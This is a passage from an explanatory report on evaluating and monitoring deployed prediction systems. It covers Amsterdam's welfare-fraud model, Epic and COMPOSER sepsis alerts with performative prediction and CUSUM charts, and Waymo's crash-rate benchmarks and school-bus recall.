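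That argument was about proportionality, but the 3% figure should also have prompted a statistical check. At that base rate, only 6% of the flags from the model in the example above would be correct. The relevant rate was probably higher than 3%, because "investigation-worthy" covers serious mistakes as well as fraud. Even so, the Council had pointed to the low base rate more than a year before the city tried the model on applicants.

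The pilot's failure doesn't settle the rest of the Council's case, and success wouldn't have either. A pilot can show how often a model is wrong and about whom, but not whether a city should score people who ask for help, or whether the money would be better spent on contacting people who are entitled to benefits but never apply, as de Zwart suggested. Elected city council members had little chance to settle those questions first, because they learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

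## Hospital sepsis alerts that change the outcomes they are judged by

A hospital alert is harder to check than a flag in Amsterdam, because the treatment that follows the alert may prevent the illness it predicted. The investigation that followed a flag in Amsterdam could not change whether the application had been sound. *Sepsis* is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Patients who receive fluids and antibiotics promptly are more likely to survive, but clinicians often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis.

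A sepsis alert is meant to get patients treated sooner. Software reads the patient's record every few minutes, calculates a risk score and warns a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold. Staff then examine the patient, order blood tests and, if an infection seems likely, start antibiotics and fluids. An accurate score doesn't help if it arrives after the doctor has started treatment, or if the nurse has stopped reading the warnings.

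### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of those stays.

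The study's main measure was the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. By these figures, it found 843 cases among 6,971 flagged stays, so about 12% of its flags were right. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time, and these were the patients an alert could have helped most.

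University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to different definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

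The timing of the predictions mattered even more. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the same model on 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, using three cut-off points.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
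| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. This explains only part of the drop. There is also less information about a patient early in a stay, and a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47.

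### The current version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. With the threshold set to find 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

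The score needed to find 60% of cases varied from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The study also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using such early scores. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases.

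*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC was 0.89 on the definition used to train the model. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model found 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all visits, and 11% of those flags were correct. Three standard definitions of sepsis gave 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases among the same patients, so a baseline is of little use without a record of the definition used.

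Version 2 seems to rely less on clinicians' suspicions. Excluding predictions made after clinicians had ordered blood cultures or antibiotics hardly changed the results. Excluding those made after the first order for lactate, a blood test used to assess sepsis, lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, still well above the first version's 0.47.

The median warning came 3.4 hours before the recorded onset of sepsis, which may still be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the recorded onset. The two studies cover different patients, but a model can apparently warn before a patient meets the official definition of sepsis and still be later than clinicians would be.

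### Whether alerts help patients

None of these studies measured whether patients did better. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) investigated this for COMPOSER, a model that alerts nurses in two emergency departments in San Diego. They compared 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before launch with 1,152 in the 145 days after.

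| | Before launch | Expected after launch without COMPOSER | Measured after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8% to 13.0%) | 9.5% |
| Received the full recommended set of tests and treatments | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5% to 51.0%) | 53.4% |

The middle column comes from a statistical model of earlier trends, adjusted for season, patient numbers, age, severity of illness and other factors. Boussina and colleagues estimate that COMPOSER cut the death rate by 1.9 percentage points, or about 22 deaths in five months. But the death rate fell only 0.8 points from its earlier average, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about two times in five. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the forecast that the death rate would otherwise have risen. A rise was plausible because the months after launch were mostly winter, when sepsis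 patients tend to do worse, but the statistical model had less than two years of data to estimate seasonal effects.

Both departments switched COMPOSER on, so there was no comparison group from the same months. Recorded sepsis cases also rose, from about 7.2 a day to 7.9. If the alert led doctors to notice and treat milder cases, the death rate among recorded cases could fall even if the alert saved no one. The patients' average severity did not change, which is some evidence against this explanation. Boussina and colleagues also report that patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor at once, but nurses probably chose that answer for the patients who looked sickest.

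The study supports the claim that care improved after launch and that COMPOSER may have contributed, but it can't show how many deaths COMPOSER prevented. A hospital in Lausanne had control wards, which San Diego lacked. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* reports that deaths among patients flagged for sepsis fell on wards using the new system but not on the control wards. The system combined an AI classifier, dashboards and a standard treatment pathway, so the classifier might have contributed little to the improvement.

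Randomised trials give stronger evidence, though their results are mixed. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues tested Epic's first model at MetroHealth in Cleveland, in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*. Doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts for 285 patients with sepsis, while the software hid them for another 313. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports a median time to antibiotics of 2.3 hours with alerts and 3.0 without. Hospital Healthcare Europe reports no significant difference in deaths. The model had scored badly at Michigan, but it appears to have sped up treatment at MetroHealth, which had built a team and a routine around it.

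A trial in Thailand, covered in the same review, found a smaller gain. With a machine-learning alert, 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60% without it. Scott and colleagues found no benefit from an alert for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, about 39% of patients received early treatment whether or not clinicians could see the alert.

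The largest trial here is SCREEN, by Arabi and colleagues (2025), which covered 60,055 admissions in five Saudi hospitals. It tested a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, not a machine-learning model. The software ran on every ward from the start, but the alerts became visible on one group of wards after another, in random order. Death rates were 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without, according to Critical Care Reviews. But after adjustment for time period and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts.

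The adjustment matters because patients with visible alerts tended to come later in the trial, which ran through the COVID-19 pandemic. Almost 12% of them had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5% of the others. A real benefit might not show in the raw figures, but its estimated size depends on how well the adjustment worked. After adjustment, patients on the alert wards were also more likely to start dialysis and to catch *C. difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on.

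*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pools 18 studies and finds a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. Pooling reduces the effect of chance, but not the effect of a bias the studies share, such as counting more mild cases after the alerts are introduced. The evidence that alerts can speed up treatment is stronger than the evidence that they save lives.

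### A working alert can look like a failing one

Suppose an alert does save lives. A hospital that monitors its accuracy may conclude that it has stopped working.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would develop sepsis under ordinary care. The alert flags 60 of them and 100 other patients. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 30 of the 60 cases. Sensitivity is again the share of cases flagged, and *precision* is the share of flags that are correct.

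| | Without early treatment | With early treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and develop sepsis | 60 | 30 |
| Flagged, but do not | 100 | 130 |
| Not flagged, but develop sepsis | 40 | 40 |
| Not flagged, and do not | 800 | 800 |
| Sensitivity | 60 / 100 = 60% | 30 / 70 = 43% |
| Precision | 60 / 160 = 37.5% | 30 / 160 = 19% |

The alert flags the same patients in both columns. The 30 people it helped count as false alarms in the records because they never became ill. If treatment had prevented all 60 cases, both measures would be zero. The base rate also falls from 10% to 7%, but the model caused this shift, unlike the one in Amsterdam.

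Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* in 2020 for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) illustrates two forms with clinical examples. A prediction can defeat itself, as when a model predicts that a patient will return to hospital soon after discharge and the extra care that follows prevents the return. It can also fulfil itself, as when doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicted that the patient would die, and the patient then dies. In the second case, the model's record looks excellent.

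Sepsis alerts can change the outcomes they are judged by, because common definitions of sepsis depend partly on what clinicians do. In the 2026 study of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, a patient counted as a case only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient showed signs of organ damage. An alert that prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics can therefore help turn a false alarm into a recorded case. Wong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, and say the wider problem has "no standard solution".

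They offer as reassurance that the hospitals recorded sepsis about as often as before and had already been using alerts from the first version, so the change was smaller than introducing alerts for the first time. But the total could also stay steady because two opposite effects cancel out. In the example, suppose early treatment prevents 30 cases, and the extra cultures and antibiotics turn 30 of the 100 false alarms into recorded cases. The records would again show 100 cases, 60% sensitivity and 37.5% precision, exactly as if nobody had acted on the alert. Such an exact balance is unlikely, but it shows why accuracy measured after launch could be misleadingly high or low.

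### Why retraining can make things worse

The hospital in the example might naturally respond to falling accuracy by retraining the model on recent patients. Suppose it raises an alert whenever the predicted risk is above 25%. The 160 flagged patients had a 37.5% risk of sepsis without early treatment. With it, only 19% of them develop sepsis in the new data, so the retrained model scores similar patients at 19% and raises no alerts. Doctors then stop treating these patients early, and the 30 preventable cases return. If the hospital retrains again on those results, the model predicts a 37.5% risk and the alerts resume.

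The retrained model correctly predicts the risk for patients who get an alert and early treatment, but a doctor wants to know the risk if nobody intervenes. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) gives a similar example from EuroSCORE2, a risk score for heart patients. A version refitted to current patients would estimate the risk that remains after doctors have seen the existing score and perhaps acted on it.

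Perdomo and colleagues worked out conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a stable model, but a stable model isn't necessarily useful. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) cites earlier work in which training a risk model to match observed outcomes made decisions worse. It argues that such models should instead predict a counterfactual outcome, such as what would happen without treatment.

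San Diego's monitoring plan may run into this problem. Boussina and colleagues check COMPOSER's sensitivity and precision every two weeks and retrain it if either falls below a set level. They call this a "predetermined change control plan", a term from medical device regulation. Setting the trigger in advance is good practice, but COMPOSER could trigger retraining by preventing enough sepsis. No retraining had been necessary when they published their results.

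### Remedies and their costs

A silent trial, like the shadow run that Amsterdam could have used, hides the model's scores from staff so that they can't affect patient outcomes before launch. Mass General Brigham tested version 2 this way, and COMPOSER's developers had doctors review its silent alerts and adjusted the model in response. A silent trial gives a clean baseline for accuracy, but patients don't benefit from the alerts during the trial, and the baseline becomes outdated as patients and treatments change. It also can't show how staff will respond to alerts. Hospitals that already depend on an alert may not be able to switch it off. Wong and colleagues (2026) would have preferred to run both Epic versions silently, but the hospitals needed one of them for patient care.

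The old version ran silently beside the live new one. The comparison was slightly unequal because only the new version's alerts could prevent sepsis cases or prompt the cultures that define them. The new version's lead is probably too large for this difference to explain all of it.

After launch, a hospital can withhold a random share of alerts and use the affected patients as a comparison group to measure how accurate the model still is and whether the alerts help. Some of these patients may develop sepsis that an alert would have prevented. In the example, 30 of every 160 alerts prevent a case of sepsis. To estimate precision to within about 5 percentage points either way, the hospital would have to withhold about 375 alerts and accept about 70 preventable cases.

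Withholding an alert at random is easier to justify when nobody knows whether it works, because the alert may do nothing or cause harm. It becomes harder to justify as evidence of a benefit builds up. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* reports that MetroHealth ended its trial early and turned the alerts on for every patient because the new routine was working well. That decision may have been right for its patients, but it meant the hospital could no longer collect clean comparison data.

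Causal adjustment is meant to recover the same information without withholding anything. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) explains that one simple approach, measuring accuracy only among patients whom doctors did not treat early, is misleading because those patients are mostly at low risk.

Suppose that 80 of the 160 flagged patients look very ill and have a 60% risk of sepsis without early treatment, while the other 80 look less ill and have a 15% risk. This time, doctors treat 60 of the first group and 20 of the second. Among the 80 untreated patients, 12 very ill ones and 9 others develop sepsis, which suggests a precision of 21 / 80, or 26%. The true figure without early treatment is 37.5%. Reweighting, which Amsterdam applied to its training data, can correct this by letting each untreated patient stand for similar patients who received treatment.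 Doctors left one in four of the very ill patients untreated, so each counts as 4. They left three in four of the others untreated, so each counts as 4/3. The adjusted precision is

(12 × 4 + 9 × 4/3) / 160 = 60 / 160 = 37.5%

The method needs no new patients, but it depends on two assumptions. The records must contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' risk. If doctors also treated people who looked grey and sweaty, but nobody recorded how they looked, the answer will still be wrong. Doctors must also have left some patients of every kind untreated. If they had treated all 80 of the very ill patients, there would be no untreated ones to give extra weight to.

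The remaining option is to rely less on accuracy and track what the alert is meant to change. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) suggests measuring how soon patients receive tests and appropriate antibiotics, whether staff can cope with the number of alerts, and whether overtreatment or inequality grows. These *process measures* respond quickly and don't penalize an alert for preventing a case. But relying on them alone is risky, because in SCREEN the share of alerted patients who received fluids within 12 hours rose from 7% to 14% while some complications became more common.

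Deaths matter more, but a change in them takes longer to detect. To detect a fall in mortality from 11.4% to 9.5% with 80% power, San Diego would need two groups of about 4,100 sepsis patients each. At 7.9 patients a day, collecting one group would take about 17 months. A hospital therefore needs both kinds of measure, preferably with a comparison group for the deaths.

### A control chart for gradual change

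Whichever measure a hospital tracks, it has to decide when a run of bad results is more than chance. A *control chart* plots the measure over time and signals when it moves outside set limits. The CUSUM chart, short for "cumulative sum", adds up small departures from the baseline, so it can detect a gradual decline that no single week would reveal. For a measure that should not rise, the formula is

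S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − m − k)

where x(t) is this week's value, m is the baseline and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S starts at zero and can't fall below it. The chart raises an alarm when S goes above a limit, h.

Suppose a hospital checks 100 alerts a week and counts those that no clinician reviews within an hour. The baseline is 20, and chance typically moves the weekly count by about 4 in either direction. The hospital wants to notice a lasting rise to 24, so it sets k to 2, half of that rise. It sets h to 16. Each week it adds the count minus 22 to a running total.

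| Week | Unreviewed alerts | Count minus 22 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 23 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 21 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 26 | +4 | 4 |
| 5 | 25 | +3 | 7 |
| 6 | 23 | +1 | 8 |
| 7 | 27 | +5 | 13 |
| 8 | 26 | +4 | 17: alarm |

A common rule, triggered when a weekly count reaches three standard deviations above the baseline (32 here), would not have been triggered in any single week. The chart can't show the cause. Staff may have tired of false alarms, or the hospital may have been short of nurses.

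Choosing h means choosing between false alarms and delay. A standard approximation gives roughly these averages for the example:

| Limit h | Time between false alarms if nothing has changed | Delay in noticing a lasting rise to 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 years | 6 weeks |
| 16 | 6 years | 8 weeks |
| 20 | 18 years | 10 weeks |

For one chart, noticing a problem two weeks sooner is well worth a false alarm every two years. A hospital that ran 50 such charts with the same limit would have a false alarm about every two weeks, and staff might start to ignore them as they ignore a bad sepsis alert. The right limit also depends on how much harm a delay could do. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) distinguishes between estimating how a model's performance has changed and limiting patients' exposure to a faulty model. A hospital that aims to limit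 exposure should accept more false alarms when a fault could kill. The same paper warns that the AUROC responds slowly, so it is a poor choice for a chart meant to give early warning.

A hospital that put raw sensitivity on such a chart could get an alarm soon after launching a successful alert, as sensitivity fell from 60% towards 43%. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* develops a CUSUM chart that accounts for the effect of treatment. Its simulations also examine how trusting a model too much can delay the discovery that it has deteriorated. If doctors treat almost everyone the model flags, few untreated patients remain to reveal its mistakes.

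## Waymo's crash record against a human benchmark

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, compares its cars' crash rate with that of people driving in the same places. It can't rerun a ride with a human driver to see what would have changed, whereas a hospital can withhold some of its alerts to learn what happens without them. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have over that distance. The comparison did not capture the times some of the cars passed school buses that had stopped for children, because nobody crashed.

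### Why tests of the software can't give a crash rate

A driverless car's software detects what is around the car, predicts what other road users will do and plans a path. Developers can test each part on recorded or simulated scenes, but how often it fails on the road also depends on how often the car meets each situation. Suppose the planner fails in 1 of every 1,000 simulations in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. A real car with this planner will fail about once in 10 million miles if it meets such a pedestrian every 10,000 miles, but about once in 100,000 miles if it meets one every 100 miles.

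*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) makes a similar objection to worst-case tests, which ignore how often the worst case occurs. It also warns that developers can tune a car to excel in a fixed set of tests while paying less attention to other situations.

A crash rate from real roads still needs a baseline. In its report on its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) argued for a human baseline limited to events that people would typically report, and for comparisons that account for road type, traffic, weather and time of day.

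### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that operators of automated vehicles must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. The human figures come from police records and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo explains on its safety page how it adjusts for several differences between the two sources.

| Difference | Adjustment | What remains |
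|---|---|---|
| Operators report even scrapes, while people report mainly larger crashes | Compare only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment | People may leave out some of these too |
| People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police | Raise the human injury rate to include them | The 32% is a national estimate, and the airbag and serious-injury rates have no correction |
| Risk varies by place, vehicle and road | Use passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, without freeways | The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars |
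| Taxis spend more time in busy districts | Weight each small area by the miles Waymo drives there | No adjustment for time of day |

The correction for unreported crashes divides the recorded rate by the share of crashes that people report. If the police record 2 injury crashes per million miles, and 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the estimate becomes 2 / (1 − 0.32), or about 2.9. Weighting by area can matter as much. Suppose people crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs. If they drive a quarter of their miles downtown, their overall rate is 3. A taxi fleet that drives three-quarters of its miles downtown should have a benchmark of 5.

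Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, they have one crash in 200 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and hits somebody else's car has one crash in 100 miles, so it looks twice as dangerous although it did no worse than either driver. Counting crashed vehicles gives the two people two in 200 miles, which is the same rate as the robotaxi's.

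These choices follow the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which recommends ways to compare crash rates after deployment. Waymo researchers published it in 2024 with outside co-authors, and according to Waymo it is becoming an international standard. Under the checklist, researchers should match the two sets of data as closely as possible and report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Increasing the distance between crashes from 250,000 to 500,000 miles halves the crash rate, but the same increase from 750,000 to 1 million miles cuts it by only a quarter. Waymo's researchers assessed their own 2025 study against the checklist in an appendix. This makes their choices easier to inspect, but people can still disagree about which human drivers a robotaxi should outperform.

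### From crash counts to a ratio

Suppose the human benchmark is 4 crashes per million miles and a driverless fleet covers 50 million miles. At the human rate it would have 4 × 50 = 200 crashes. If it has 40, the *rate ratio* is

40 / 200 = 0.20

or 80% fewer crashes. A different 50 million miles would have produced a slightly different count. The *Poisson distribution* describes how much the count of rare, independent events varies by chance. For a count of 40, it gives a 95% interval from 28.6 to 54.5. Dividing both by 200 gives a ratio between 0.14 and 0.27.

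This interval accounts for chance in the fleet's count, but not for a mistake in the benchmark. If the true human rate is 20% lower, at 3.2 per million, the prediction falls to 160 crashes and the ratio rises to 0.25, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.34. More driving doesn't correct this error. After 500 million miles and 400 crashes, the ratio against the faulty benchmark would still be 0.20, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.22, which excludes the correct ratio of 0.25.

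### Results to June 2026

The counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes, and the intervals are calculated from those counts using the method above. Waymo includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Most serious result of the crash | Predicted at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
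| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The categories overlap, since a crash with a serious injury also counts as one with any injury. A crash counts as serious only if a police report confirms it, and Waymo lists a case as unknown until it obtains the report. With so few cases, a couple of late reports could noticeably change the result. If they raised the number of serious crashes from three to five, the reduction would be 91%.

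Results for single cities need more caution. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, the benchmark predicts about 10 such crashes, so zero is strong evidence of a real reduction. In Atlanta, it predicts about 2, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have none about one time in seven by chance.

The reductions also differ by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 predicted for human drivers, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 predicted. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the predicted ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares such shares across all companies that report to NHTSA. The method doesn't need mileage, which most companies don't publish, but it can't show whether a company's cars crash more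 or less often than people.

The peer-reviewed studies cover fewer miles than the newer figures, so their results are much less certain. An early version of the first, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles against a human rate of 2.80, a reduction of 85%. Over 7.14 million miles, that is about 3 crashes instead of 20. The published version gives 80%, and one extra crash would account for the difference. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* reports that it found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. At today's benchmark, that would be about 2 crashes instead of 12, which is compatible with a reduction anywhere from 40% to 98%.

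### What the record can show about deaths

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) puts the US average at about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have 2.7 fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. The average is only a rough guide because it includes freeways and country roads. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, human drivers would match that record by chance about one time in fifteen. If Waymo's cars really have 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, the company would need about 720 million miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating it, or roughly 2.4 billion miles if the reduction is 50%.

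Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to compare its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers, and it doesn't report deaths separately. It has already published a human benchmark for fatal crashes, and says it will make the comparison once it calculates that a difference could be detectable. Publishing the benchmark first is good practice because it makes it harder to choose a flattering one after seeing the results.

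For now, the evidence that Waymo's cars reduce deaths is indirect. Fewer serious injuries should usually mean fewer deaths, and the cars don't speed or have drunk drivers. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations test the software only on selected crashes, so they can't provide a death rate either.

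### How the benchmark has changed

Release notes from Waymo (2025) record the main changes to the comparison.

| Release | Change | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | First release, using average rates for whole areas | |
| October 2024 | Waymo weights the human rate by where its cars drive | Benchmarks rise by 18% to 29% |
| October 2024 | Waymo counts injuries of unknown severity | A few more Waymo crashes count |
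| June 2025 | Waymo adds serious injuries and stops displaying police-reported crashes | The headline outcomes change |
| September 2025 | Waymo ends the comparison for all property damage, after NHTSA changes its reporting rules | That series stops |

The weighting raised the human injury rate from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. A fleet with 0.80 injury crashes per million miles would have gone from 73% fewer than human drivers to 79% fewer without driving any differently. A graph of the two published percentages would make this look like an improvement. Waymo avoids some of this confusion by keeping its old files available and continuing to publish comparisons with the unweighted benchmark, so readers can recalculate earlier results by the new method.

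The revision seems justified, because outsiders had asked whether taxis drive in riskier areas than most people do, and the data showed that they do. But the revision also favours Waymo. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the current reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Removing the weighting by area as well, using the 29% from 2024, would lower it to about 66%. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo to be no better than the average driver.

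Waymo's decision to drop police-reported crashes from the display is harder to judge. Waymo says California's police records leave out many crashes with only property damage, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. But Waymo's lead was also smaller on this measure. In the study of 7.1 million miles, the published reduction was 55% for police-reported crashes and 80% for injury crashes. The figures for police-reported crashes are still in the downloadable files.

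The benchmark can also become outdated. The files up to September 2025 are labelled "2022benchmark", which suggests human data from that year. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as comparing its results to March 2026 with human drivers "over the same period", so Waymo may since have updated the human data. If people now crash less often than in 2022, the old data makes Waymo look better by comparison than it should. The overall benchmark also depends on where the cars drive. San Francisco's human injury rate, 6.71 per million miles, is more than three times that of Phoenix, so expanding in cities with lower rates lowers the benchmark.

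Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers is a poor way to detect a decline in Waymo's own driving. If the cars' injury crash rate tripled, it would still be 46% below the human benchmark. Pooling every mile since the service began also hides changes. If a faulty software release had doubled the injury crash rate for 20 million miles, it would have added about 13 crashes to the 183, and the overall reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%. Waymo pools its releases because smaller groups give less precise estimates, and it relies on separate checks to approve each new release. Using a control chart to compare the crash rate over recent miles with a forecast of the fleet's own rate would detect a decline sooner.

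### Independent analysis and other human benchmarks

Waymo chooses the benchmark, counts the crashes and supplies the mileage, which is a reason to doubt the comparison. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, reports its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

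That is a reduction of 68%, with an interval of about 60% to 76% based on the count of 64 crashes. The researchers also had to judge which crashes people would report, and that adds uncertainty. If they had counted 50% more crashes, the reduction would have been 53%. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found 81% fewer, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The results varied widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven little. Missing police reports in California might explain some of San Francisco's weaker result, although Los Angeles is also in California.

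The analysis is independent of Waymo in its main judgements, but its lead author, Eric Teoh, co-wrote the RAVE checklist with Waymo's researchers, and the mileage still comes from Waymo. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so IIHS could count 50 comparable crashes involving cars from Waymo's former rival Cruise but could not calculate a crash rate. IIHS concluded that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

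Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. They also help to answer the objection that Waymo's modern cars should be compared with other modern cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent models, a slightly harder benchmark, it had 86% and 90% fewer.

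Waymo's cars can also be compared with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used data on Uber trips in San Francisco and found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, while Cruise's crashed considerably more often. The Waymo result covers only about a million miles. Waymo says that public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers are too limited to cover the range of outcomes it reports.

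It gives a similar reason for not using sober drivers as the benchmark: nobody records how many miles sober and drunk people drive. Excluding drunk drivers would probably have a modest effect. If they covered 2% of the miles and had 20% of the injury crashes, removing them would lower the benchmark crash rate by 18%, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 78%.

Critics could also point out that a robotaxi between rides has nobody inside to injure. Waymo answers this fairly well by noting that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that airbag crashes, which don't depend on having a passenger, have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

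### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely installed a software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. An older feature made the cars keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, explains that with the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it. The car then drove on while children might still have been crossing. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, so retesting it by itself might not have revealed the problem. This is another example of the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described.

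Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. By Waymo's count, the fault had led to 12 police citations and no collisions, so it added nothing to the crash record.

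The Austin school district documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses. Tanya Topka of NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped in an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district recorded five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

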